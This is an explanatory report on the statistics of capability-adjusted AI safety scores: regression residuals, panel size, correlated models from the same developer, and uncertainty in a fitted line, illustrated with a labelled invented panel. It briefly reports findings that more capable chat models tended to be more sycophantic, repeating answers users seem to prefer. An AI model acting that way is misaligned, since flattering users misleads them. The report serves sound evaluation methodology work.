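# Why too few frontier models make capability-adjusted safety scores unreliable

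## What does it mean to adjust a safety score for capability?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks for testing how an AI model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or repeats a common falsehood. The model's result is its safety score, and in this report a higher score always means safer. A capability-adjusted safety score compares that result with what models of similar general ability usually get. To calculate it, an analyst plots safety against ability for a group of models, fits a straight line through the points, and scores each model by its distance above or below the line.

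Adjusting a safety score for capability is ordinary regression, and a regression line fitted to few points is uncertain. A comparison includes at most a few dozen frontier models, the most capable models of their time. An adjusted score therefore has error from the fitted line as well as from the test.

### Why a raw safety score can rise with ability

A model can get some safety questions wrong through incompetence alone. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an audit of benchmarks by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. A grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to answer a question about them without relying on a stereotype about age. To do that, it must keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence in the passage. A model that reasons better will do better on such questions even if its developer has done nothing to reduce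 bias.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They gave 26 chat models a score for general capability and correlated it with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks. They report correlations as percentages, where 100% would mean that the two scores rank the models in exactly the same order. For ETHICS, which tests whether a model understands everyday moral norms, the correlation was 82.2%. That is about as high as the correlation they cite for comparison, 81.5%, between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests of much the same skills.

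Some correlations were negative. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. It was −87.5% on the biology part of WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons and counts ignorance as safe, because models that know more biology also tend to know more dangerous biology. Raw scores on these tests make more capable models look less safe, and adjusting for capability would move them up.

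The most capable models behind those figures were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both now far behind the frontier. The pattern has persisted at least into models released by March 2025. Across 100 such models with downloadable weights, Ai2 found that general reasoning correlated at 0.85 with BBQ and −0.89 with WMDP. How much there is to adjust for depends on the benchmark, however. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, correlated with reasoning at only 0.32 and aligned mainly with a separate safety dimension.

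How closely a safety score tracks capability can also depend on how researchers compute the score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on the safe and the unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, correlated at 0.16 for the same models and answers.

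None of these correlations establishes a cause. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have also had more time and more techniques for making them safe. Where safety training and capability have grown together, fitting a line to the two scores attributes the whole gain in safety to capability, so the adjustment removes some of the effect of real safety work along with the effect of capability. One capability score and one safety score per model are not enough to separate the two effects.

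### Reducing ability to one number

Adjusting a safety score for capability requires a capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results on general ability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues built theirs from twelve such benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics set GSM8K and the common-sense test HellaSwag. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

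Next they applied principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. That combination is the first principal component. If $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$C_i = \sum_{j} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_j w_j^2 = 1.$$

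This single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the table for the 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have not had the later training that makes a model a chat assistant. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, with zero as the group's average. Because the scores are relative, adding or removing a model changes the column means, variances and weights, which slightly shifts every other model's capability score.

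Wang and colleagues instead averaged rescaled results on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They caution that the two benchmarks measure static knowledge and leave out planning and tool use. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues against using principal components at all. The method assumes that no part of a benchmark result is specific to that benchmark, so the capability score probably fits too closely to the tests used to compute it. The paper favors factor analysis, which separates out the benchmark-specific part.

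A more basic problem is that a single number may not fully capture a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score and finds that it predicts benchmark results well, but also reports that some models specialise. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data with a second component, which separates out models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. If a safety test requires a lot of coding, two models with equal capability scores could get different results because one codes better, and the adjustment would treat this as a difference in safety.

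Safety scores have the same problem, if anything more severely. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A safety score, adjusted or not, is therefore best read as a result on one named benchmark.

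### From a correlation to a residual

*Safetywashing* uses Spearman correlations, which compare the models' order on one score with their order on the other. Each correlation describes a benchmark rather than any particular model, and it doesn't estimate how many points of safety usually go with a point of capability. To judge whether a model is safer than its capability would predict, an analyst needs an expected safety score for that model, which the line provides.

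Ren and colleagues recommended designing benchmarks that correlate little with capability, rather than adjusting scores for it afterwards. They doubted that a norm of controlling for capability would hold, because once a safety metric becomes popular, there is strong pressure to improve it by the easiest route, which is to make the model more capable. Wang and colleagues did adjust for capability, using ranks. They regressed the models' ranks on each safety measure against their ranks on capability, then correlated the variation that capability did not explain. After this adjustment, safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether an AI agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) across 19 models.

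The version that matters from here on uses the scores themselves, as researchers in image classification had done earlier. Call the set of models in the regression the panel, and let it have $n$ members. Model $i$ has capability score $x_i$ and safety score $y_i$, and bars denote averages over the panel. The fitted line gives each model a predicted safety score

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1 x_i.$$

The least-squares method chooses the intercept $b_0$ and the slope $b_1$ that make the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. Penn State's *Simple Linear Regression*, a university course text, gives the solution:

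$$b_1 = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad b_0 = \bar{y} - b_1\bar{x}.$$

The second formula makes the line pass through the point of averages $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$. The slope is the change in predicted safety score for each extra point of capability.

A model's capability-adjusted safety score is its residual, $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$, which is its actual safety score minus the score predicted from its capability. Penn State illustrates residuals with the heights and weights of ten students. One student is 63 inches tall and weighs 127 pounds, the second lightest of the ten. The regression line predicts 120.1 pounds at that height, so the residual is +6.9 pounds and the student is heavy for their height. Similarly, a model with a low safety score has a positive residual if its predicted score is even lower.

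Scatter is the typical distance of models from the line. Its exact form is the residual standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{n-2}},$$

where the divisor is $n-2$ because the data have already supplied two numbers, the slope and the intercept.

Two properties of least squares affect how to read an adjusted score. First, the residuals in a panel always sum to zero. If every model's safety score rose by ten points, the line would rise by ten points and no residual would change. A positive residual therefore means that a model is safer than the panel's norm for its capability, which is not evidence that it is safe. Second, the residuals always have zero correlation with capability within the panel. This is the purpose of the adjustment, but it holds only for the capability score used in the fit. Noise in that score flattens the slope, which leaves some of the effect of true ability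 in the residuals.

### An invented panel of 24 models

The numbers below are invented. They describe no real models or benchmark, and their only purpose is to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the panel | $n$ | 24 |
| Mean capability score | $\bar{x}$ | 50 |
| Sum of squared capability deviations | $\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2$ | 2,400 |
| Mean safety score | $\bar{y}$ | 60 |
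| Slope of the fitted line | $b_1$ | 0.5 |
| Scatter | $s$ | 8 points |

Capability scores typically lie 10 points from the mean, since 2,400 divided by 24 is 100, and the square root of 100 is 10. The intercept is $60 - 0.5 \times 50 = 35$, so the fitted line is $\hat{y} = 35 + 0.5x$.

Model A in this panel has a capability score of 70 and a safety score of 76. The line predicts a safety score of $35 + 0.5 \times 70 = 70$, so the residual is $76 - 70 = +6$. Model A's raw safety score is 16 points above the panel's average. Its higher capability predicts ten of those points, and the other six are the residual. The scatter around the line is 8 points, so a residual of that size is not unusual.

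Model B has a capability score of 40 and a safety score of 64. Its predicted safety score is 55, so its residual is +9. Model A leads B by 12 points on raw safety scores but trails it by 3 after adjustment. The adjustment is made to reveal reversals like this, but an error in the line is also most harmful in these cases.

Capability explains about 30% of the variance in safety scores in this panel, a moderate relationship equivalent to a Pearson correlation of 0.55. A scatter of 8 implies a sum of squared residuals of $22 \times 64 = 1{,}408$, and the line accounts for another $0.5^2 \times 2{,}400 = 600$, so capability explains 600 of the total 2,008.

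### Two samples behind every residual

A residual is the difference between two estimates, and each of them rests on its own sample.

The model's safety score $y_i$ comes from a sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the designers might have written. If a model passes a share $p$ of $m$ independent pass-or-fail questions, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error from the draw, is

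$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

In Miller's illustration with fictional models, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points on a benchmark with 5,000 questions and about 3 points on one with 164. This is item noise, which is present in a single model's score regardless of how many other models are tested.

The predicted score $\hat{y}_i$ comes from a line fitted to a sample of models. Penn State distinguishes a line fitted to a sample from the line for the whole population, and points out that another twelve students would have given a different fitted line in its example. Another 24 models would also give a different line. The gap between the fitted line and the population line is line error, and it affects the adjusted score of every model measured against the fitted line.

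Models A and B show how adjusted scores can change while raw scores stay the same. Suppose a different panel of models with the same averages had produced a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The line would predict 68 for model A and 56 for model B, giving both a residual of +8. B would lose its lead, even though neither model's raw score had changed. A standard error of the kind Miller recommends would not capture this uncertainty, because it reflects only the sampling of questions and treats the set of models as fixed.

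An adjusted score is normally used to claim that a model is safer or less safe than its ability would lead one to expect. That expectation has to cover models that developers could have built, or will build next year, at the same level of ability, so the 24 models in the panel are a small sample. If they are all the comparable models there are, someone who only wants to describe them can fairly treat the line through them as a fact about those models. Wang and colleagues present some of their own correlations this way, as descriptions of a fixed list of models.

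## How many comparable models are there, and how many are independent?

The invented panel of 24 models is about as large as many real ones. Wang and colleagues used 20 models, and Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models from eight developers. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, also from eight developers, give safe and usable advice to people with few real options, such as refugees and stateless people.

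Larger panels exist, but many of their models are well below the frontier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 chat models by 36 developers. The smallest had about 1 billion parameters and the largest about 1 trillion. Thirty-six of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen series. Seventeen came from OpenAI, including small versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but not the full-size ones.

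### Counting models at frontier scale

One way to count frontier models is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The research group Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify models posing systemic risk. The list runs to mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold. Three of the 33 generate video, and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. That leaves 29 finished language models from 12 developers, with 16 of the models coming from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

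Even these 29 models differ widely in training compute. GPT-4 took an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and Grok-3 about 22 times as much. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above $10^{26}$ FLOP. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These May 2025 projections count only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations.

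The number of models above a fixed training compute threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, but many of them will be far behind the best by then. Epoch AI instead defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

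The number of models near the frontier has grown more slowly. In a typical year since 2010, three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and Epoch AI projects 11 a year by 2030 if the trend continues. A panel of a few dozen models, all near the frontier at release, would therefore have to cover several years.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. Epoch AI's projection counts training runs, so it treats V3 and R1 as one model, but a benchmark table could list them as two.

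### Why some models drop out

To fit a line, an analyst needs both scores for every model, measured under similar conditions. Conditions vary a lot because some models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and some can use tools such as web search or a code interpreter. A safety score for a model with tools may reflect the tools as much as the model.

Using the same settings for every model only partly solves the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per question and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). This limit is harmless for a model that answers at once, but it could cut off a model that reasons at length first.

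Missing scores reduce the number of models further. Of the 192 models in that study, 23 lacked results on at least one of the eight benchmarks, among them Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. For another 35, the automated judges failed to return a valid score for at least one answer. That left 134 models, 30% fewer, for the analysis of what the benchmarks have in common. An analyst who needs only one safety benchmark would lose fewer. Still, if the models that drop out differ in safety from those that stay, perhaps because the scoring software cannot score certain kinds of refusal, the line fitted to the remaining models is biased as well as uncertain.

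A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accessed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies hosting them. When they repeated a truthfulness test after two months, one model's results changed on 33.6% of the questions, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. A capability score and a safety score measured in different months may therefore come from different systems.

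Public panels omit unreleased models, and developers don't choose at random which models to release. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best, so outsiders saw only one of them. If a developer chooses which model to release partly by safety score, the published score will also tend to be higher than the same training recipe would usually produce.

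When a developer withdraws a proprietary model, outside researchers can still use its old scores but can't run new tests on it. A safety benchmark written in 2026 therefore cannot have results for a proprietary model withdrawn in 2025. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, so open-weight models will tend to make up a larger share of the older part of a panel than they did of the market at the time.

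### The cost of adding older and smaller models

Including weaker models makes the panel larger, but a low safety score may not have the same cause in a weak model as in a strong one. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh and colleagues scored each model from 1 to 5 on whether it understood the user's situation and on whether its advice was safe to follow. The four weakest models scored between 2.11 and 2.97 for understanding and at most 2.07 for safety. The other eleven scored at least 3.65 for understanding and between 2.56 and 3.08 for safety.

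The weakest models often misread the situation, so some of their dangerous advice probably came from incompetence. The stronger ones mostly understood it and still gave advice that could get the user hurt. A line fitted to all 15 models mainly reflects the gap between these two groups. It is less informative about how safety changes with ability among the stronger models. In that group, Claude Opus 4.8 understood users better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.15 against 3.87) but gave slightly less safe advice (2.86 against 2.95).

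Capability benchmarks provide a more direct test of whether a pattern among weak models holds for strong ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao used results from 30 models to learn how to predict another model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. Their best method had a typical error of 1.93 when the 30 models covered the same range of ability as the models to be predicted. The error rose to 11.36 when they learned from the bottom half of models and predicted the top 30%, and was still 8.58 when they learned from the bottom 70%.

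The error from averaging a random tenth of the questions, which uses no other models, barely changed, rising from 3.54 to 3.82. The sampled questions therefore still represented the strong models fairly, and the failure came from the relationship learned from weaker models. The size of that failure does not carry over to safety scores, because predicting a benchmark from its own questions is a different task from predicting safety from capability. But the safety line also depends on a relationship learned from the panel, and it has no answers from the new model's safety test to correct it.

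Epoch AI faced the same choice when it estimated undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. Developers get better results from the same compute each year, so Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It also didn't apply the curves to reasoning models, for which the relationship between compute and scores may be different. With the few models left, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates of how difficult and informative each question is are specific to the set of models they used, and that future models will need new estimates.

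An analyst therefore has to choose between a few similar models, which leave the line uncertain, and many dissimilar ones. The larger set gives a more precise line, but it may be the wrong one for the models of interest.

### Why related models are not separate observations

Even when all the models in a panel are comparable, they may provide less information than their number suggests. Models from one developer usually share training data, safety training methods and a refusal policy. If a company trains all its models to be unusually cautious, they will all tend to score above the trend line on a test of refusing harmful requests. A fifth model from that company mostly confirms what the first four showed about the company, and adds little information about how safety depends on capability in general.

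For this purpose, models are independent if their distances from the line are unrelated. Two models from one developer may have similar safety scores just because they are similarly capable, but the line already accounts for that. Only similarities that remain after this adjustment cause a problem.

Company names are not enough to identify all of these relationships. The 192-model list of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes NVIDIA and Nous Research models built on Meta's Llama. It also includes a DeepSeek model with Qwen in its name, because DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on the output of its own R1. Two entries in the list appear to be the same model under different names.

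In the same study, a 40-question test could tell two models apart on at least one benchmark in all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models. In 24 of those 41 pairs, both models came from the same developer, although same-developer pairs make up only about 7% of all possible pairs in the full list of 192 models. Some of this similarity may come from similar capability, which the study did not control for. Most models from the same developer were still distinguishable, so treating them as copies would be too strict.

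Yang and Chen measured how strongly item noise, the error from drawing a finite sample of questions, correlated among five models fine-tuned from the same Qwen2.5 base. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the overall score, which weighted a large benchmark and a small one equally. The small benchmark contributed most of the error in that score, and the models were less alike on it.

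These two numbers show that the same models can be closely or loosely related depending on the score, so an analyst cannot assume that a correlation measured on one benchmark holds for another. Neither number is the correlation between distances from a safety line, which also reflects real differences between models.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much information related observations lose. Suppose a panel has $n$ models, with $m$ from each developer. (In the previous section $m$ was a number of questions.) Each model's distance from the population line has variance $\sigma^2$. The distances of two models from the same developer correlate at $r$, and those of models from different developers are unrelated. The variance of the average distance is then

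$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)r\right].$$

The first term on the left comes from the models' own variances, and the second comes from pairs of models from the same developer, since each of the $n$ models belongs to $m-1$ such pairs. If the models were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would give as much information.

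If the 24 models in the invented panel came from 6 developers with 4 models each, a within-developer correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The 24 models would then carry as much information as $24/2.5 = 9.6$, or about 10, independent models. Other correlations give the following numbers.

| Within-developer correlation | Design effect | Effective number of models |
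|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

Doubling the panel to 48 models by adding more from the same six developers would raise the effective number of models only from 9.6 to 10.7, because the design effect is 4.5 with 8 models per developer. Doubling it with models from six new developers would raise the effective number to 19.2.

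Real panels are uneven, with many models from some developers and one from others. Comparative biologists have a more general formula for such cases, because related species pose the same problem as related models. Two species that split recently share most of their evolutionary history, so measuring both is not like measuring two unrelated animals. Bartoszek (2018), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, describes an earlier result in which 49 mammal species carried only as much information about an average as 6 independent ones. The formula is

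$$n_e = \mathbf{1}^{T} R^{-1} \mathbf{1},$$

where $R$ is the table of correlations between all pairs and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If models are related only within developers, a developer with $m$ models adds $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ to the total. At a correlation of 0.5 this is always less than 2, however many models the developer has. The 36 Qwen models in the largest panel would count as 1.9.

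The table applies the formula to the panels above, again assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Panel | Models | Developers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 8 | 11 |
| Finished language models on Epoch AI's list | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, full list | 192 | 36 | 51 |

The 26-model panel has 11 more models than the 15-model one but only about two more independent models (11.4 against 9.5 before rounding), largely because eight of its models belong to a single Qwen series. These figures are illustrative, since the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The true correlation is probably higher on tests that depend on company policy, such as refusals, than on tests where developers have no distinctive approach. The formula also treats developers as unrelated, so it overstates the number of independent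 models when one developer builds on another's model.

### Averages and slopes

The design effect is exact for an average when the groups are equal in size, but it is only a guide for the slope of a line. Relatedness affects the slope differently depending on where each developer's models lie on the capability scale. With the same assumptions as before, the variance of the slope changes by the factor

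$$(1-r) + r\,\frac{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i-\bar{x})\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $g$ runs over developers.

If each developer's models all have the same capability, this factor equals the design effect. Four highly capable models from a cautious developer then raise the right-hand end of the line and make it steeper. If each developer's models are balanced around the panel's average capability, the inner sums are zero and the factor falls to $1-r$. A developer's caution then raises the whole line without tilting it. Comparing that developer's strong and weak models cancels out the caution they share, so the slope is more certain than with independent models.

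For 24 models from 6 developers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.5. For estimating the slope, the panel could be equivalent to anywhere from 10 to 48 independent models. The Qwen models used by Ren and colleagues run from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters and cover much of the capability range, so they are better for estimating the slope than their effective number implies. A panel of only flagship models would lack this advantage. A precise slope alone does not make adjusted scores reliable, because a residual also depends on the height of the line.

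Bartoszek makes a similar point about species. He compares three definitions of effective sample size, which give different values for the same data because they measure different kinds of information.

### Fourteen models, seven families

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In the study, three copies of a model answered multiple-choice questions and then discussed their answers. Sometimes the discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one, which the researchers call a collapse. They wanted to know whether a short preliminary test of how readily a model changes its answer under pressure would predict which models collapse most often.

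Li and colleagues planned to analyse 18 models, but only 14 remained after attrition and data checks, and six of those were Qwen models. They averaged the models within each family, which left seven data points. In design-effect terms, this treats models in the same family as perfectly correlated.

Across the seven families, the test and the collapse rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 (p = 0.012). The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. But more accurate models also collapsed less often, so the test may only have been measuring capability. After adjusting for the accuracy of the initial majority, the correlation was still 0.77, but the p-value rose to 0.088, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The paper therefore does not describe the test as a capability-adjusted predictor.

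A correlation of 0.77 is large. With 14 independent models and the same adjustment, its p-value would have been about 0.002 by the usual approximation. The evidence therefore looks strong if the study has 14 observations and inconclusive if it has seven.

Seven is probably too low a count of independent models. The collapse rate among the six Qwen models ranged from 5% to 48%, and averaging them discarded that variation. The effective number is between 7 and 14, but there are too few data to narrow it further. Li and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.86 across all 14 models without adjusting for accuracy, so the association does not depend on the averaging. It is unclear whether it holds after adjusting for capability.

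### Predicting a family the panel has never seen

Another way to test whether families matter is to fit the relationship without one family and see how well it predicts that family's results. Bowyer and colleagues did this with their benchmark predictions, holding out five families in turn: Qwen, with nearly 60 models, and families from Google, IBM, Meta and the Chinese developer 01.AI, with about 20 each.

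On unseen families, the typical error of their best method rose only from 1.90 to 1.92. Some other methods did worse, with one going from 4.54 to 5.43. The 95% interval around the best method's error grew much more, from ±0.05 to ±0.18. The test covered well over a hundred models, but each run tested a single family, so the average was taken over only five families. Differences between those families probably account for much of the extra uncertainty.

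The small change in error is encouraging because it means a relationship learned from some developers can hold for others. But the task was easier than adjusting a safety score, because the method had the new model's own answers to a tenth of the questions, which would already reveal much of what was unusual about its family. A fitted safety line uses only the new model's capability score, so if the developer is unusually cautious, the whole effect of that caution appears in the residual.

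That is a problem only for some uses of the residual. Someone who wants to know whether a company's models are safer than their capability predicts would want the residual to reflect the company's caution. That caution becomes a problem when the same company supplies many of the models used to fit the line, because it then shifts the line against which other companies' models are measured.

### Why clustered standard errors do not solve the problem

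Statistical software offers a correction that requires no guess about $r$. Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a developer and assume only that different developers are independent. For the slope, the basic version is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_1) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i-\bar{x})e_i\right)^2}}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

For each developer, the formula multiplies each model's residual by that model's distance from the average capability and adds up the results. It then squares each developer's total and adds up the squares. Each developer contributes one total, however many models it has, so a panel of 24 models from 6 developers gives 6 numbers for estimating the uncertainty.

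Six developer totals are too few to estimate a standard error reliably. Least squares forces the totals to sum to zero, so only five can vary independently. In an idealised case with normally distributed errors and equally informative developers, the true standard error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. With 60 developers, the range would be about 0.85 to 1.2 times.

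The estimate also tends to be too small, because the fitted line has already adjusted to the errors that the formula is meant to measure. In the extreme case where all the models came from one developer, there would be a single total, which least squares makes exactly zero. The estimated uncertainty would then be zero, even though a panel from one developer provides almost no information about the others. Software usually multiplies the estimate by a correction for small numbers of groups, but this cannot supply the missing information.

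Uneven panels make this problem worse, because one developer with many models spread widely in capability can dominate the sum. In the debate study, six of the 14 models were from one family, and Li and colleagues treat their family-clustered estimates as descriptive rather than as confirmation of the result. It is also doubtful that developers are independent when NVIDIA and Nous Research build on Meta's models. An analyst could group models that share a base, but that would leave even fewer groups from which to estimate the error.

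## How uncertain is a line fitted to a few dozen models, and when does it overfit?

Model B had a better adjusted score than model A with a slope of 0.5, but the two were equal with a slope of 0.4. Whether that matters depends on how much the slope would vary between panels. The standard error of the slope measures this variation, and an analyst can estimate it from a single panel.

### The standard error of the slope

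Let the population line be $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance of model $i$ from it. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Method of Least Squares for Simple Linear Regression* (2015), a set of lecture notes, substitutes $y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \varepsilon_i$ into the formula for the fitted slope. The result is

$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

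The fitted slope equals the true slope plus a weighted sum of the models' distances from the population line. If those distances average zero at every level of capability, the fitted slope is right on average. If they are also independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_1) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

The population scatter $\sigma$ is unknown, so the analyst uses the panel's scatter, which is 8 points in the invented panel. The standard error is then $8/\sqrt{2{,}400} = 0.16$. A 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors on each side of the estimate, more than the 1.96 that would apply if the scatter were known exactly, because the scatter is also estimated from the 24 models. The interval for the slope runs from 0.16 to 0.84, so ten extra points of capability could go with 1.6 to 8.4 extra points of safety.

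The comparison between models A and B depends only on the slope. A has 12 more points of safety and 30 more points of capability, so its lead after adjustment is $12 - 30b_1$. This lead is −3 at the fitted slope, but it ranges from −13.2 to +7.2 across the interval. We therefore can't tell from this panel which model is safer for its capability.

A wider range of capability makes the slope more precise, because it increases the sum under the square root. Limiting the panel to frontier models has the opposite effect. If 24 frontier models typically lay 5 points from their average capability instead of 10, with the same slope and scatter, the standard error would double to 0.33. The interval would run from −0.18 to 1.18, so the panel could not show whether safety rises or falls with capability.

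### The standard error of the line's height

To calculate a residual, an analyst needs the height of the line at the model's capability. Since the fitted line passes through the point of averages, its height at capability $x$ is $\bar{y} + b_1(x-\bar{x})$. The average safety score contributes an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The slope contributes its own error multiplied by the distance from average capability. These two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the standard error of the height is

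$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{y}) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

In the invented panel this gives the following values, which are the same for models equally far below the average.

| Capability score | Standard error of the line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the average) | 1.6 points | ±3.4 |
| 60 | 2.3 points | ±4.8 |
| 70 | 3.7 points | ±7.6 |
| 80 | 5.2 points | ±10.7 |

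At Model A's capability score of 70, the population line could plausibly be anywhere from 62.4 to 77.6, so the model's adjusted score of +6 could be anywhere from −1.6 to +13.6. Model B's capability is closer to the average, so its adjusted score of +9 has a narrower interval, from +4.2 to +13.8. The panel gives fairly good evidence that B is safer than the norm for its capability and much weaker evidence that A is.

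Both standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. With 96 independent models spread over the same range, the intervals would be about ±1.6 at average capability and ±5.1 at a capability of 80.

The scatter, which is the natural yardstick for judging whether a residual is unusual, is uncertain too. If the distances from the line are normally distributed, a measured scatter of 8 points from 24 models is compatible with a true scatter of 6.2 to 11.3. Model B's residual would be 1.5 times the scatter at the bottom of that range and 0.8 times at the top. For medical researchers predicting outcomes such as blood pressure, Riley, Snell and colleagues recommend in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* at least 234 subjects plus one for each predictor to know the scatter to within 10%. That would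 mean 235 models for a line with capability as its only predictor.

### What the formulas assume

These standard errors are valid only if the models are independent, the scatter around the line is even, and the relation between capability and safety is linear. Related models are not independent. If the effective number of models is about 10 instead of 24, the interval at average capability grows from ±3.4 to at least ±5.4.

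Scatter may be uneven because safety scores usually have a maximum, and models that score close to it have less room to differ. On a hard test, the strongest models may instead vary the most. Suppose half the panel had a capability score of 40 and a scatter of 4 points, while the other half had a capability score of 60 and a scatter of 10.6. The average variance would still be about 64, and the formula would still give a standard error of 5.2 points at a capability of 80, but the correct figure would be 6.2. At a capability of 40, the formula would overstate the standard error, giving 2.3 points instead of 1.2.

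Adding more models does not remove the error that comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relation. If safety rises with capability and then levels off, a line fitted mostly to weaker models keeps rising, so the strongest models get low adjusted scores even if they are typical for their capability. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, warns that linear predictions are free of systematic error only if the true relation is exactly linear. He adds that the assumptions behind most of the theory are "rarely even close to true in practice."

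Fitting a line by least squares doesn't show whether the true relationship is curved. The residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with capability even when the straight-line model is wrong, as explained in the Carnegie Mellon University notes. Plotting the residuals can reveal a strong bend, but with only three or four models at the top of the range, a slight bend is hard to distinguish from a few unusual models.

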